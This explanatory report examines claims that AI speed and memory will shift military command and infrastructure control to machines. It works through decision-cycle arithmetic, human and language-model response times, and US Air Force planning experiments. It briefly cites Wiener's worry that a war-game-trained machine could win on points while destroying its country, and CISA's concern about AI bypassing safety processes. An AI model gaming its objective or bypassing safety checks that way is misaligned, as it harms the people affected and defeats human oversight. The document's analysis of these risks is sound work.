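# Speed and Memory Advantages of AI in Military Command and Critical Infrastructure Control

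## The claim that machines think faster and remember more

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can process some kinds of information much faster than people can, and they can store and retrieve far more of it. Both abilities matter to armed forces and to the operators of critical infrastructure (power grids, waterworks, pipelines and chemical plants), because a decision that comes late or overlooks a known fact can kill people. Military staffs have used software to help with decisions for decades, and automatic devices have run industrial equipment for even longer. Many recent systems, though, learn from data instead of following rules that an engineer wrote, and some produce plans and reports in ordinary language. Supporters hope these systems will provide earlier warning and better plans, while critics fear that errors will spread before anyone notices them and that human supervision will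 be nominal.

Much of the discussion rests on one argument, which its users rarely write out in full:

1. Machines process information faster than people.
2. Machines retain more information than people, and recall more of it.
3. Some military and industrial tasks reward speed and recall.
4. So control of those tasks will pass to machines, either because the people in charge choose to hand it over or because competition forces them to.

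The conclusion does not follow as it stands. An advantage in one step of a task has to improve the whole task, and the time saved has to be worth more than whatever people lose in accuracy or in the ability to correct mistakes.

Competition also puts more pressure on armies than on water companies to adopt faster controllers, because an army that turns one down may lose a battle, or at least believe that it will, whereas a water company loses only a little efficiency. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), speed, low cost and resistance to radio jamming all favour weapons that need less human direction, and commanders who struggle to keep pace then delegate more of their tactical decisions as well. The paper also gives arguments in favour of such weapons, namely that a machine without fear or anger might apply the laws of war more consistently than a soldier and that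 a faster war might be shorter, but it cautions that speed can escalate a conflict as easily as end it.

Annett (2026), a research fellow at the US National Defense University, makes the boldest current version of the claim in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*. She argues that events across land, sea, air, space and computer networks already move too fast for unaided human thought, and that the advantage will go to whoever can act coherently at the speed of computers. She gives no measurements of these speeds. Her essay is good evidence that the argument has reached military institutions, but it is not evidence that the premises are true.

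Infrastructure agencies sound less enthusiastic. Nine of them, from seven countries, published the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA's) *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers, sensors and actuators that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. CISA and its partners begin by listing AI's benefits as efficiency and productivity, better decisions, lower costs and improved customer experience, but not speed. The risks they name include models of a process that match the real one less closely over time, and AI that bypasses a safety process.

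### Neurons and processors

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), raised the worry about speed in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He claimed only that machines outpace people "over a limited range of operation", but even this troubled him. People might not understand what a machine was doing until long after it had finished, when their criticism would be too late to matter. He compared them to a driver who reacts to a wall after the car has hit it.

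Half a century later, Sotala (2012) gave a fuller list of machine advantages in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*. The paper considered hypothetical minds, both human minds copied into software and artificial intelligences with general abilities. A mind that performed sequential steps twice as fast as a brain could think twice as many thoughts in the same time. Sotala expected this advantage to be clearest in time-critical decisions. Even a mind only 10% faster would gain more than an extra month every year. In a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher examined the paper and gave the name "Decisive Advantage Thesis" to the claim that such advantages could be decisive. Sotala himself was more careful and left open how far anyone could realise them.

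Nick Bostrom, also a philosopher, put numbers on the comparison in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage included in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. A biological neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor of the time ran at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, against 300 million metres a second for light in an optical link. These figures compare parts and are a poor guide to how long a job takes. Bostrom explains that anything a brain does in under a second can use no more than about a hundred steps in sequence, so the brain relies on billions of neurons working at once. A hundred steps at 200 a second take half a second. If a program needs a billion steps to do the same job, a 2-gigahertz processor also takes half a second,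 despite running ten million times faster than a neuron.

Later writers have tried to allow for this. If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a web page that repeats the comparison, considers the possibility that one neural operation is worth a thousand transistor operations. At a billion switchings a second against a hundred firings, the machine would still be ten thousand times ahead, but that result depends on the thousand, which is an assumption. Dettmers (2015), a researcher responding on his own blog to an earlier forecast of this sort, objected that the connections between neurons also process information, which he estimated raises the brain's computational complexity by several orders of magnitude. His objection doesn't change the firing rate, but it does change how much work each firing represents, and there is no settled figure for that.

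There is a second obstacle, and it would remain even if someone did settle the figure. Modern computers gain much of their power by doing many things at once, and Sotala used Amdahl's law to show the limit of that approach. If a fraction *f* of a job can run in parallel on *n* processors, the job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

If nine tenths of a job is split across a thousand processors, the whole job runs about 9.9 times faster. Even a million processors would not make it more than ten times faster, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before.

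Faster software shortens only the part of a decision that it handles. Suppose a headquarters takes an hour over a decision, with twenty minutes spent waiting for reports, thirty on analysis and ten on getting orders out. Software that does the analysis a thousand times faster cuts those thirty minutes to under two seconds. The whole decision then takes about half an hour, so the headquarters works twice as fast. That is a real gain, but far less than a thousandfold, and the next improvement has to come from better radios or quicker reporting.

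Extra computing power may improve how well a task is done even when it cannot make the task faster. Sotala suggested that it could act like a larger working memory, allowing a system to pursue more lines of thought and consider more factors at once. People can hold about four or five items in mind at a time, according to the Bostrom passage on AI Impacts. Bostrom warned against comparing that figure with the size of a computer's memory chips, though he did expect digital minds to have larger working memories. He also cited an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits in long-term memory, less than a cheap smartphone, and noted that copies of one program could share whatever any of them had learned. However, a system that has stored a fact may still fail to retrieve it when a decision depends on it.

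The fair comparison is between a machine and a whole organisation, because armies and power companies rely on staffs, maps and filing systems rather than one unaided brain. Sotala observed that organisations can add people to gain parallel speed, but not serial speed. A headquarters of fifty officers can read fifty reports at once, although no single officer reads any faster.

### The control loop

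A thermostat is a simple example of a control loop, a repeated cycle of measuring a situation, choosing an action, acting and measuring again. It measures the temperature of a room, compares the reading with the set temperature, switches the heater on or off, and measures again. The US standards institute NIST, in its 2023 guide to the security of operational technology, calls this a "closed loop" because the output (warmth) affects the input (the next reading). A heater on a timer runs in open loop, following its settings regardless of the room's temperature. If a person switches the heater on and off, it is in manual mode.

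If the thermostat had a processor a thousand times faster, the room would still take twenty minutes to warm up, because the processor wasn't causing the delay.

Speed can mean low latency or high throughput. Latency is the delay between an input arriving and the resulting output or action. Throughput is the number of items a system handles in a given time. A program that sorts ten thousand photographs an hour has high throughput, but if each photograph sits in a queue for twenty minutes, the latency is too high for a commander who needs one immediately.

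Military command runs on the same loop. Command and control is the set of people, procedures and systems by which commanders direct forces. Measurements reach the command post as drone video, radar tracks and radio reports. Staff officers assemble them into a picture of the situation and draft several courses of action, which are plans stating which forces do what and when. The commander picks one, orders go out, vehicles move, and new reports show whether the plan is working. Some reports are late or wrong, and the enemy tries to make more of them late or wrong.

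Sensors along a gas pipeline send pressure and flow readings to a control room through a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which operators use to monitor and control distant equipment. NIST lists electricity, water, oil and natural gas distribution among the uses of SCADA. An operator or a program detects rising pressure and commands a valve to move. The valve takes time to turn, the gas takes time to respond, and then the next reading comes in. On an ordinary day no opponent is involved, and these physical delays determine how fast the process runs.

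Soldiers usually describe their version of the loop using the terms of John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. His OODA loop divides decision in conflict into observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting. Boyd's readers disagree over how far he thought speed alone wins, but the four stages help show where a machine contributes. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, place decision-support systems mainly in the observing and orienting stages. These systems sort information or propose actions and leave the decision to a person. They can also generate and rank courses of action for the deciding stage. They do not move tanks or fill fuel trucks, so the acting stage takes as long as before.

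### Approving, vetoing, or neither

The delay a person adds depends on what the designers let that person do. If someone must approve each action, which engineers and soldiers call having a human *in* the loop, the system can run no faster than that person reads, thinks and answers. If someone can only veto actions, the human is *on* the loop. The system then acts without waiting, but the supervisor has to notice a mistake, understand it and intervene before the action becomes irreversible. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody approves or vetoes individual actions. People set the limits beforehand and read the record afterwards.

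Annett values human approval for decisions that commit a country to something, and human supervision with a veto where tempo matters more. She adds a third arrangement, a human "near the loop" who keeps influencing how the machine frames a problem and where its thresholds lie. She wants authority to move between these arrangements as tempo and danger change. Plants already have a form of this. NIST recommends that systems be able to fall back from full automation to emergency operation with more human involvement, and then to manual operation. The timing is awkward because operators take over when something has already gone wrong.

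To veto a machine's decisions, people need a working off switch and enough information to know when to use it. Wiener compared the lack of such information to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but the patient cannot stand because the body sends back no feedback about its own position. People in charge of a machine that takes in data faster than they can follow have the same problem and do not know when to switch it off. Approval can also become a formality, since an officer with a few seconds to check a suggested target may simply agree with it, a habit known as automation bias.

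### Four kinds of system

People who argue about the use of "AI" in control rooms may have quite different machines in mind. Wood and colleagues would avoid the word in such debates as far as possible, because an objection to one type of system often doesn't apply to another. Claims about speed and memory need to be assessed separately for at least four types.

Fixed rules are the oldest form of automated control. A thermostat follows one, and so does a protective relay, which disconnects grid equipment when a measurement crosses a set limit. These devices need hardly any memory, and they can be extremely fast because they only apply a rule that an engineer set years earlier. Their speed is not evidence of what AI can do, because they don't use AI.

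An optimiser starts from a model of the problem, a goal and a set of constraints, and searches for the best plan it can find, such as which power stations to run tomorrow. In one case that Sotala took from a report by US presidential advisers, better algorithms improved performance more than faster hardware did. Performance on a benchmark production-planning problem improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with hardware contributing a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms about 43,000. An optimiser can still quickly produce an unsuitable plan if its model leaves out something important, such as a flooded road.

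A learned controller's responses come from training data or practice rather than from rules written by an engineer. Wiener described an early program of a similar kind, which played checkers and adjusted how it weighted the pieces based on the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the person who had programmed it. A trained controller can react very quickly because the slow work happened in training, but its responses depend on the situations covered there. Wiener warned that nobody could train a machine on enough real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the game's scoring differed from what a country really wanted, the machine might achieve a victory on points that destroyed the country.

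Language models, the newest of the four, learn from very large amounts of text and produce text. Their suppliers offer them to military staffs for briefings, draft reports and explanations. The models read far faster than any officer, but they generate an answer piece by piece, so a long one can take many seconds, far longer than a relay takes to act. The claim about memory applies most naturally to language models, because they can take a large amount of material into account at once, up to a limit called the context window.

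Real products mix these types. Palantir, an American software company, sells a platform called MetaConstellation that combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors. According to Wood and colleagues, learned models identify vehicles and buildings in the images, fixed rules written by users trigger alerts, and a language interface answers questions in plain English. Much of that description relies on Palantir's own claims. Even if those claims are accurate, they give no single speed for the platform, because an alert may fire immediately while an analyst is still typing the question about it.

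Testing the claim about speed means checking, for each system, how much sooner the complete decision arrives and whether it is as good as the slower one. Testing the claim about memory means checking whether the right fact reaches the person or program that needs it, and whether that fact is still true. Some tasks benefit from an answer in milliseconds, while others benefit more from an extra hour of thought than from an hour saved. If a rival or a runaway process forces the pace, it also matters whether anyone can still see an error in time to stop it.

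## How much faster a complete decision becomes

How much time a machine saves depends on how long a person would take to do the same task. A person needs a fraction of a second to press a button in response to a light, but hours to read a thick file.

### How fast people react and read

Simple reaction time is the shortest time in which someone can respond to an expected signal when only one response is possible. In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton found that young people could respond to something they saw in under 190 milliseconds (ms). Later laboratories reported longer and widely varying times, which *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) attributes partly to delays in the computers used for timing. The introduction to *Diurnal Variation in Visual Simple Reaction Time between and within Genders* gives a range of 231 to 397 ms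 for earlier studies. In *Stimulus-dependent deliberation process leading to a specific motor action*, volunteers took about 265 ms on average to press a key when an arrow pointed right. Electrodes detected a response over the visual part of the brain after about 110 ms, which leaves roughly 150 ms for everything else, including moving the finger.

People take longer to react when they have to choose between several responses. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the rate in classic choice-reaction experiments at about 5 bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among eight equally likely buttons is therefore three bits and takes about 0.6 seconds. People in these experiments already knew which button went with which signal. An operator who first has to work out what an alarm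 means will need much longer.

Zheng and Meister list reading at 28 to 45 bits per second. If English carries about one bit per letter and a word has five letters, that is a brisk 340 to 540 words a minute. At this pace, a 150-page file with 500 words per page takes two to four hours to read.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister's main claim is that human behaviour in general runs at about 10 bits per second. For each activity, they work out how many different outcomes a person could have produced, ignoring variations that make no difference to the task, then convert that number to bits and divide by the time taken. An expert typist, for example, writes 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist works at 10 bits per second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying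 random letters.

Finger speed might limit the typist, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, and one record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, which gives 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. The senses take in around a billion bits per second, a hundred million times more than behaviour seems to use.

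Ten bits per second is a round figure for results that range from about 5, for memorising binary digits, to between 30 and 50, for recognising objects. Some of the best-known examples come from champions, whereas people in the typing study averaged only 51 words a minute (The New York Times, 2024), or about 4 bits per second. The estimate also depends on what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) gives about 39 bits per second for speech counted as sounds but about 13 for speech counted as words.

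Some critics object that the method misses most of what the brain does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei found the case for conscious tasks convincing, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), but he noted that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Zheng and Meister reply that nobody has shown how unconscious perception could add much to what the brain learns from its surroundings. Their reply addresses learning better than it addresses balance and movement. The disagreement matters less for a control room, where the output is a command. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains, the rate measures how much uncertainty a person removes each second about the outcome of a task, so the force of a keypress doesn't count because it doesn't change the text.

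The more important limit for someone supervising a machine may be that people do one thing at a time. They have to get through one of two competing tasks before they can respond to the other, and even chess grandmasters consider moves in sequence. Meister told Scientific American that almost nothing is known about why. An operator facing forty alarms has to take them in turn, while a computer can compare forty readings with their limits almost at once.

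### Relays, small networks and language models

A protective relay typically decides within one or two cycles of the alternating current, or about 17 to 40 ms. Programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and conveyors, typically repeat their whole program every few milliseconds or few tens of milliseconds.

A small learned controller can be just as quick. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, trained a network with about 266,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to play a simple shooting game. On an ordinary processor, its median decision took 2.14 ms, but one in ten took longer than about 16 ms. The game advanced every 28.6 ms whether or not a decision had arrived. Averages can mislead designers of control systems, because a single late decision may be an important one.

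Large language models are much slower to respond. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures the time from sending a request to receiving the first token (about four characters of text) of the answer, including any time the model spends reasoning first. The figures below come from the firm's page *GPT-6 Astra*, about the model that OpenAI released in September 2026 and has since followed with GPT-6.2 Astra.

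| Reasoning effort | Wait before the answer begins | Estimated time per benchmark task | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.07 s | 3.1 min | 43 |
| Medium | 5.91 s | 6.6 min | 52 |
| High | 36.70 s | 8.0 min | 55 |
| Extra high | 96.50 s | 9.4 min | 55 |
| Maximum | 200.35 s | 19.2 min | 57 |

The model produces 45 to 49 tokens a second at every effort setting, so the extra time comes from how much it writes. It used 54.3 million tokens to complete the benchmark at maximum effort, compared with 10.3 million at low effort. Moving from high to maximum effort makes the wait more than five times longer and adds two points to the score.

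Tools add further delay. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* estimates the task times in the table by dividing the number of tokens by the output speed, and the speed tests leave out the time that tools take to run. A model that has to search a database or operate other software will take longer than these estimates. In OpenAI's own simulation, reported in *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of carrying out jobs on a computer. The older GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored lower, so a new generation can be both faster and better.

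Language models have a much clearer advantage in reading. According to Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, the headline wait is an equally weighted average over four kinds of request, one of which contains about 100,000 tokens, or roughly 150 pages. If the average at low effort is about 3 seconds, the model typically starts answering the long request within about 12 seconds. A person would need two to four hours to read the same pages. Astra also writes quickly, at 45 tokens a second. By the measure used for the typist, that is about 180 bits per second, or eighteen times the typist's rate. However, much of that text is reasoning that the user may never see, and the measure doesn't account for whether an order is correct.

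Such a model still cannot replace a relay. In the 3 seconds before Astra starts to answer at its lowest setting, a 60-hertz power supply goes through more than 180 cycles. Renting more servers would allow more requests to be answered at the same time, but each would still take seconds. The request also has to travel to a data centre and the answer has to travel back, whereas a relay sits next to the equipment it protects.

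Models decide faster when their answers are shorter. In *StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026), models answered multiple-choice questions about situations that kept changing. The median response time was 2.35 seconds for Astra at low effort and 0.23 seconds for Jev, a commercial model designed for quick decisions. Jev took about as long as a person takes to press a key, but in that time it also processed a page of rules and evidence. The last column of the following table is a rough judgement that leaves some margin for slow responses.

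| System | Delay | Deadlines it can reasonably meet |
|---|---|---|
| Small learned controller (Shin and colleagues) | 2 ms median, over 16 ms in one case in ten | Tens of milliseconds, with occasional misses |
| Protective relay | About 17 to 40 ms | Tens of milliseconds |
| Person pressing a key at an expected signal | About 190 to 400 ms | Half a second to a second |
| Jev, multiple choice (Lin and Wang) | 0.23 s median | About a second |
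| Astra at low effort, multiple choice (Lin and Wang) | 2.35 s median | Ten seconds or more |
| Astra at maximum effort (Artificial Analysis) | 200 s before the answer begins | Tens of minutes |
| Astra operating a computer (OpenAI) | About 40 minutes per task | Hours |

### The limit set by the other steps

Suppose a headquarters needs 60 minutes to go from a new report to forces in position, and 20 of those minutes go on planning. If the steps follow one another, the new total is

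new total time = unchanged steps + (accelerated step ÷ speed-up)

A planner that works twenty times faster cuts planning from 20 minutes to 1, so the full cycle falls from 60 minutes to 41 (40 + 1). The headquarters is then about 1.5 times faster (60 ÷ 41 = 1.46). An infinitely fast planner would save only one more minute. Amdahl's law applies to the steps of a military task just as it does to the parts of a computation.

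The remaining 40 minutes go to waiting and to moving equipment. A satellite can photograph a road only when it passes overhead, and a remote gauge may report only at set intervals. Messages wait for a radio link, or for someone to read them. An officer with the authority to approve the plan may be busy with another one. Then the equipment has to move, and a convoy travelling at 40 kilometres an hour needs half an hour to cover 20 kilometres. Chemical plants have similar delays in their valves and pipes. Their deadline is the process safety time, the interval between a failure and the hazardous event it would cause if nothing were done.

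The formula can overstate the benefit. If crews refuel their vehicles while the staff plans, and refuelling also takes 20 minutes, a faster plan doesn't get anyone moving sooner. The software may also create work. If officers spend 19 minutes checking a plan it produced in 1 minute, the cycle takes 60 minutes again.

However, a headquarters could change how it works, which the formula doesn't account for. Staff with a one-minute planner could start planning 19 minutes later and still finish on time, using more recent reports. They could also revise the plan whenever something changed. Even a modest saving can be decisive when there is a deadline. For example, cutting the cycle from 60 minutes to 41 would allow staff to reach a decision about a convoy that is due to leave in 50 minutes before it departs.

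Staff could instead ask for twenty plans instead of one in the original 20 minutes, but someone would have to compare them. If each plan ran to a thousand words, one officer would need between 37 and 59 minutes to read all twenty at the reading speeds given earlier. The next section describes US Air Force experiments that tested planning software against human staff. The value of such results depends partly on how much of the reading and comparison was included in the measured times.

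Mistakes also take time. If a faulty plan forces the headquarters to repeat the whole cycle, and the fast planner fails with probability *p* on each attempt, the average time to a successful result is 41 ÷ (1 − *p*) minutes. That reaches 60 minutes when *p* is about 0.32. If the old, slower plans never failed, a fast planner that gets nearly one plan in three wrong saves no time, even if every mistake is harmless and somebody always notices it.

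### Fast answers and correct answers

Lin and Wang directly measured how much late answers hurt performance. Their test covers software debugging, an assembly station, customer support calls and voice-controlled presentations. In each, a program keeps applying the model's last answer until a new one arrives. For example, the model must decide whether to pause a call recording while a customer reads out card details. If the right answer arrives two seconds late, the recorder has already captured two seconds of card numbers. The score is the share of time for which the applied decision is correct, averaged over situations that update at intervals from half a second to eight seconds.

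Ignoring delay, Astra at low effort gave the right answer 99.9% of the time. It scored only 49.5% in the live test because it spent nearly half the time applying outdated answers. Jev was right only 62.4% of the time ignoring delay, but scored 58.5% in the live test. The situations were scripted, so the models' decisions didn't affect what happened next. In a real control loop they would, and a late or wrong command could make the next decision harder.

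Turning off reasoning raised one model's live score but lowered another's. GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, responded 0.77 seconds sooner without reasoning. Its accuracy fell from 95.8% to 81.9%, but its live score rose from 52.1% to 55.5%. For the related GPT-5.6 Luna, accuracy fell from 89.9% to 43.5% and the live score from 45.5% to 30.9%. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise found that the best balance between speed and quality varies by task, and that a quicker but worse answer can produce better results in time-critical work such as high-frequency trading and competitive gaming.

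Improving a system that does badly in real time requires knowing whether its decisions are late or poor. Shin and colleagues measured the two effects separately in a network that had learned by imitating a scripted player that could read the exact positions of its enemies. They made the scripted player wait as long as the network would have taken before each move, and the delay alone lowered its shooting accuracy by 6.5 to 8.7 percentage points. The network, with similar delays, did a further 6.3 to 8.6 points worse because its decisions were poorer. On a second computer, which hardly ever missed a step of the game, the loss from waiting disappeared but 5.6 points of loss from poorer decisions remained, so a faster network would have helped only on the first computer.

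They also simulated a conveyor belt on which each part had to be sorted within 400 ms. When decisions arrived after that deadline, the better decision-maker lost its advantage because the part had already gone past.

Designers can combine a fast system with a slow one that corrects it. In Lin and Wang's tests, pairing a quick model from the company Perplexity with Astra gave the best result, 69.5%, compared with 63.4% for the quick model alone. Lin and Wang calculated these results from separate recordings, so they don't show how the two models would perform while sharing the same equipment. Performance also depends on the rule for settling disagreements. When situations changed every second, Jev scored 56.7% alone but 49.4% when paired with Terra, because Terra's slow answers, which were accurate about the past, could overwrite Jev's newer ones.

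The best choice depends on how quickly the situation changes. If the right decision changes every 10 seconds, a model that is always correct but takes 2.35 seconds will apply the wrong decision almost a quarter of the time. With hourly changes, that falls to less than a tenth of one percent. At the slowest pace in Lin and Wang's test, with updates every 8 seconds, Astra had the highest score of any single model, 87.5%. A headquarters that allows 20 minutes for planning can wait 200 seconds for an answer to begin, and has little reason to accept a worse plan to get it sooner.

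## Planning operations and listing targets faster

In a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, the US Air Force has tested how much planning time software can save. Software companies typically spend two weeks at an office in Las Vegas building a tool for one narrow part of command and control. Battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, then try the tools in a simulation.

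In the first experiment, according to ExecutiveGov, crews worked through a combat scenario with their usual equipment and then a similar one with the new tools. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports the Air Force's claim that planning became seven times faster without more mistakes. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since the crews had just done a similar exercise.

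### Eight seconds against sixteen minutes

The task in DASH-2, an Air Force wargame in July 2025, was to pick the best available weapon for an already identified target. Six companies and a team of Air Force programmers took part. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, explains that it takes a long time to find a combination that works, because an attack might need one weapon on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link.

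Major General Robert Claude told reporters that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense calculated that the tools were 400 times faster per plan. They delivered their full set of plans 120 times faster than the staff did. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the tools were sixteen times faster, which would cut 16 minutes of work to one minute rather than eight seconds.

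The numbers of plans don't match either. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, and that the machines produced 30 times as many options as people did. That implies people produced about ten per problem, but Claude counted three. The officials may have been describing different tools or different parts of the exercise. Henley works in the public affairs office of an Air Force wing, and all these figures come from the service that ran the experiment.

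Officials also differed over quality. Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that one change to a company's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Claude said some of the machines' plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and he blamed them on the two-week deadline. Both accounts could be true if people also made many mistakes.

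The eight seconds don't include the time staff need to find those errors. If they can check each of the ten machine plans in less than about 95 seconds, they still finish in less than the 16 minutes they would have spent writing three plans themselves. If checking takes longer, they save no time, although the commander has more plans to choose from. The tools in DASH-2 ranked their recommendations, so an officer could check only the top three and spend five minutes on each. That works only if the ranking is good, because a weather error might also push a bad plan to the top.

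### The best tool and the typical crew

In DASH-3, in September 2025, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain had the harder task of producing whole courses of action, including the supporting aircraft, fuel, timing and routes, for problems ranging from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship. People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The machines took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97%.

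A crew takes 19 minutes to produce a plan, and 48% of its plans are viable. If it has to start again whenever a plan fails, it needs about 40 minutes on average to get a viable one. The best machine needs about one minute. That is a large advantage, even if the published figures are quite inaccurate.

Ohlund also said that the machines were "up to 90% faster", which doesn't fit the other numbers, since going from 19 minutes to under one minute is a cut of about 95% or more. He may have had a different baseline in mind, such as a ten-minute job cut to one minute.

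The 97% is the score of the best of several tools, while the 48% describes people in general. The published accounts don't include a score for the average tool or the best crew, or the number of plans the judges marked. Choosing the top scorer after the test tends to overstate how good it is. For example, if seven tools each produce valid plans 85% of the time and judges mark 20 plans from each, there is about a three-in-four chance that at least one tool will score 95% or better by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 49 percentage points, but it could account for part of it.

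The people were also at a disadvantage. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund said the organisers had deliberately taken operators outside their normal training and put them under stress. Most knew air operations but also had to plan for ships, satellites and electronic warfare, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Because the real performance data are classified, everyone worked with unfamiliar substitutes. These were new to the tools too, but stress and unfamiliarity affect people far more.

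Much of the AI tools' advantage seems to have come from memory. People and tools both received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, from the commander's general intentions to spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered what the documents said. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. Crews who knew the weapons well or had a good reference table might have closed some of the gap without AI.

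The winning company's developers had also done a lot of work beforehand to standardise the data, correct the spreadsheets and translate the written guidance into a form their software could use. The time of under a minute does not appear to include any of this work. In a war, someone would have to repeat at least part of it whenever the data changed.

DASH-3 also left out most of the weather effects that had caused trouble in DASH-2. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Organisers watched for hallucinations (false or irrelevant output from an AI model) and reported none. One of the operators, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the machine plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, so an officer needs more than a minute to complete them.

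Ohlund did not claim the tools were ready for use. In the Air Force's model, writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan, and DefenseScoop reports that the whole command process involves 52 separate decisions. If each of the 13 steps succeeded 97% of the time and nobody corrected mistakes, only about two thirds of the plans would be sound. Staffs do correct mistakes, but doing so takes time.

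### What happens when the steps are joined

In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger experiment, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH), which linked three of these steps. One tool identified what the crew could do about a target, the next matched weapons or other capabilities to the target, and the last built full courses of action. Different companies wrote the tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data from one tool to another.

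*Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes Captain Adam Sochia, whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier. With the tools, the team completed five or six in the same time. This gain is much smaller than the factors of 16 to 400 from DASH-2, but it may be a better guide to what a headquarters would notice, because it covers more of the work and includes the people doing it. Each tasking still took roughly 8 to 12 minutes. If the software needed only seconds, as in the earlier experiments, people presumably spent most of that time reading, choosing and correcting.

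Sochia's comparison is one officer's account, and a week of practice with the scenario would have made his team faster anyway. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that the data were still being analyzed, though early trends pointed to much faster decisions. A later DASH experiment, which Henley describes in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, produced further claims of acceleration but no published times or success rates. Ohlund wants future scenarios to include problems with no perfect answer. Plans for such problems will be harder to score as viable or not, because the experts may disagree.

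The staffs of the large regional commands may spend weeks planning a campaign, while battle managers work in minutes. The Pentagon's main project for these staffs is Thunderforge, run by its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology. According to DefenseScoop (2025), Thunderforge is meant to draft operations plans and orders, wargame courses of action automatically, and compare their risks. Scale AI, the lead company, is working with Microsoft and the weapons maker Anduril, and promises that people will always oversee the software. The first users are the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* describes plans to use the project's work in a Pacific exercise that pits headquarters staff against a simulated enemy.

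Thunderforge reportedly makes mission analysis 36% faster, but the figure comes through a vendor, and no known test report shows what the task was, who did it or how often they repeated it. Even if the figure is right, it covers only mission analysis, which is one part of planning. In the previous section's example, a headquarters spends 20 of its 60 minutes on planning. Cutting all of that planning time by 36% would save about seven minutes, so cutting only the mission analysis by 36% would save less.

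Militaries may save more time by revisiting procedures they have left unexamined for years. US air forces traditionally spend 72 hours on deliberate planning for each day's flights. *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes reconsidering that timetable in light of decision-support software, and using such software to help resupply artillery units with ammunition.

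### How Maven turns data into targets

Palantir's Maven Smart System is already used in war. It began in 2017 as Project Maven, which used computer vision to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, explained the current version at a Palantir conference in March 2026, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how it works.

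Maven combines signals from air-defence radars, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other reports on a single map of the battlefield. Machine-learning models help identify what is there. Commanders can then ask the system to list targets of one type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. From late 2024, Anthropic's language model Claude helped with this work. The Pentagon later barred Anthropic, which had refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and recruited OpenAI and other companies to replace it.

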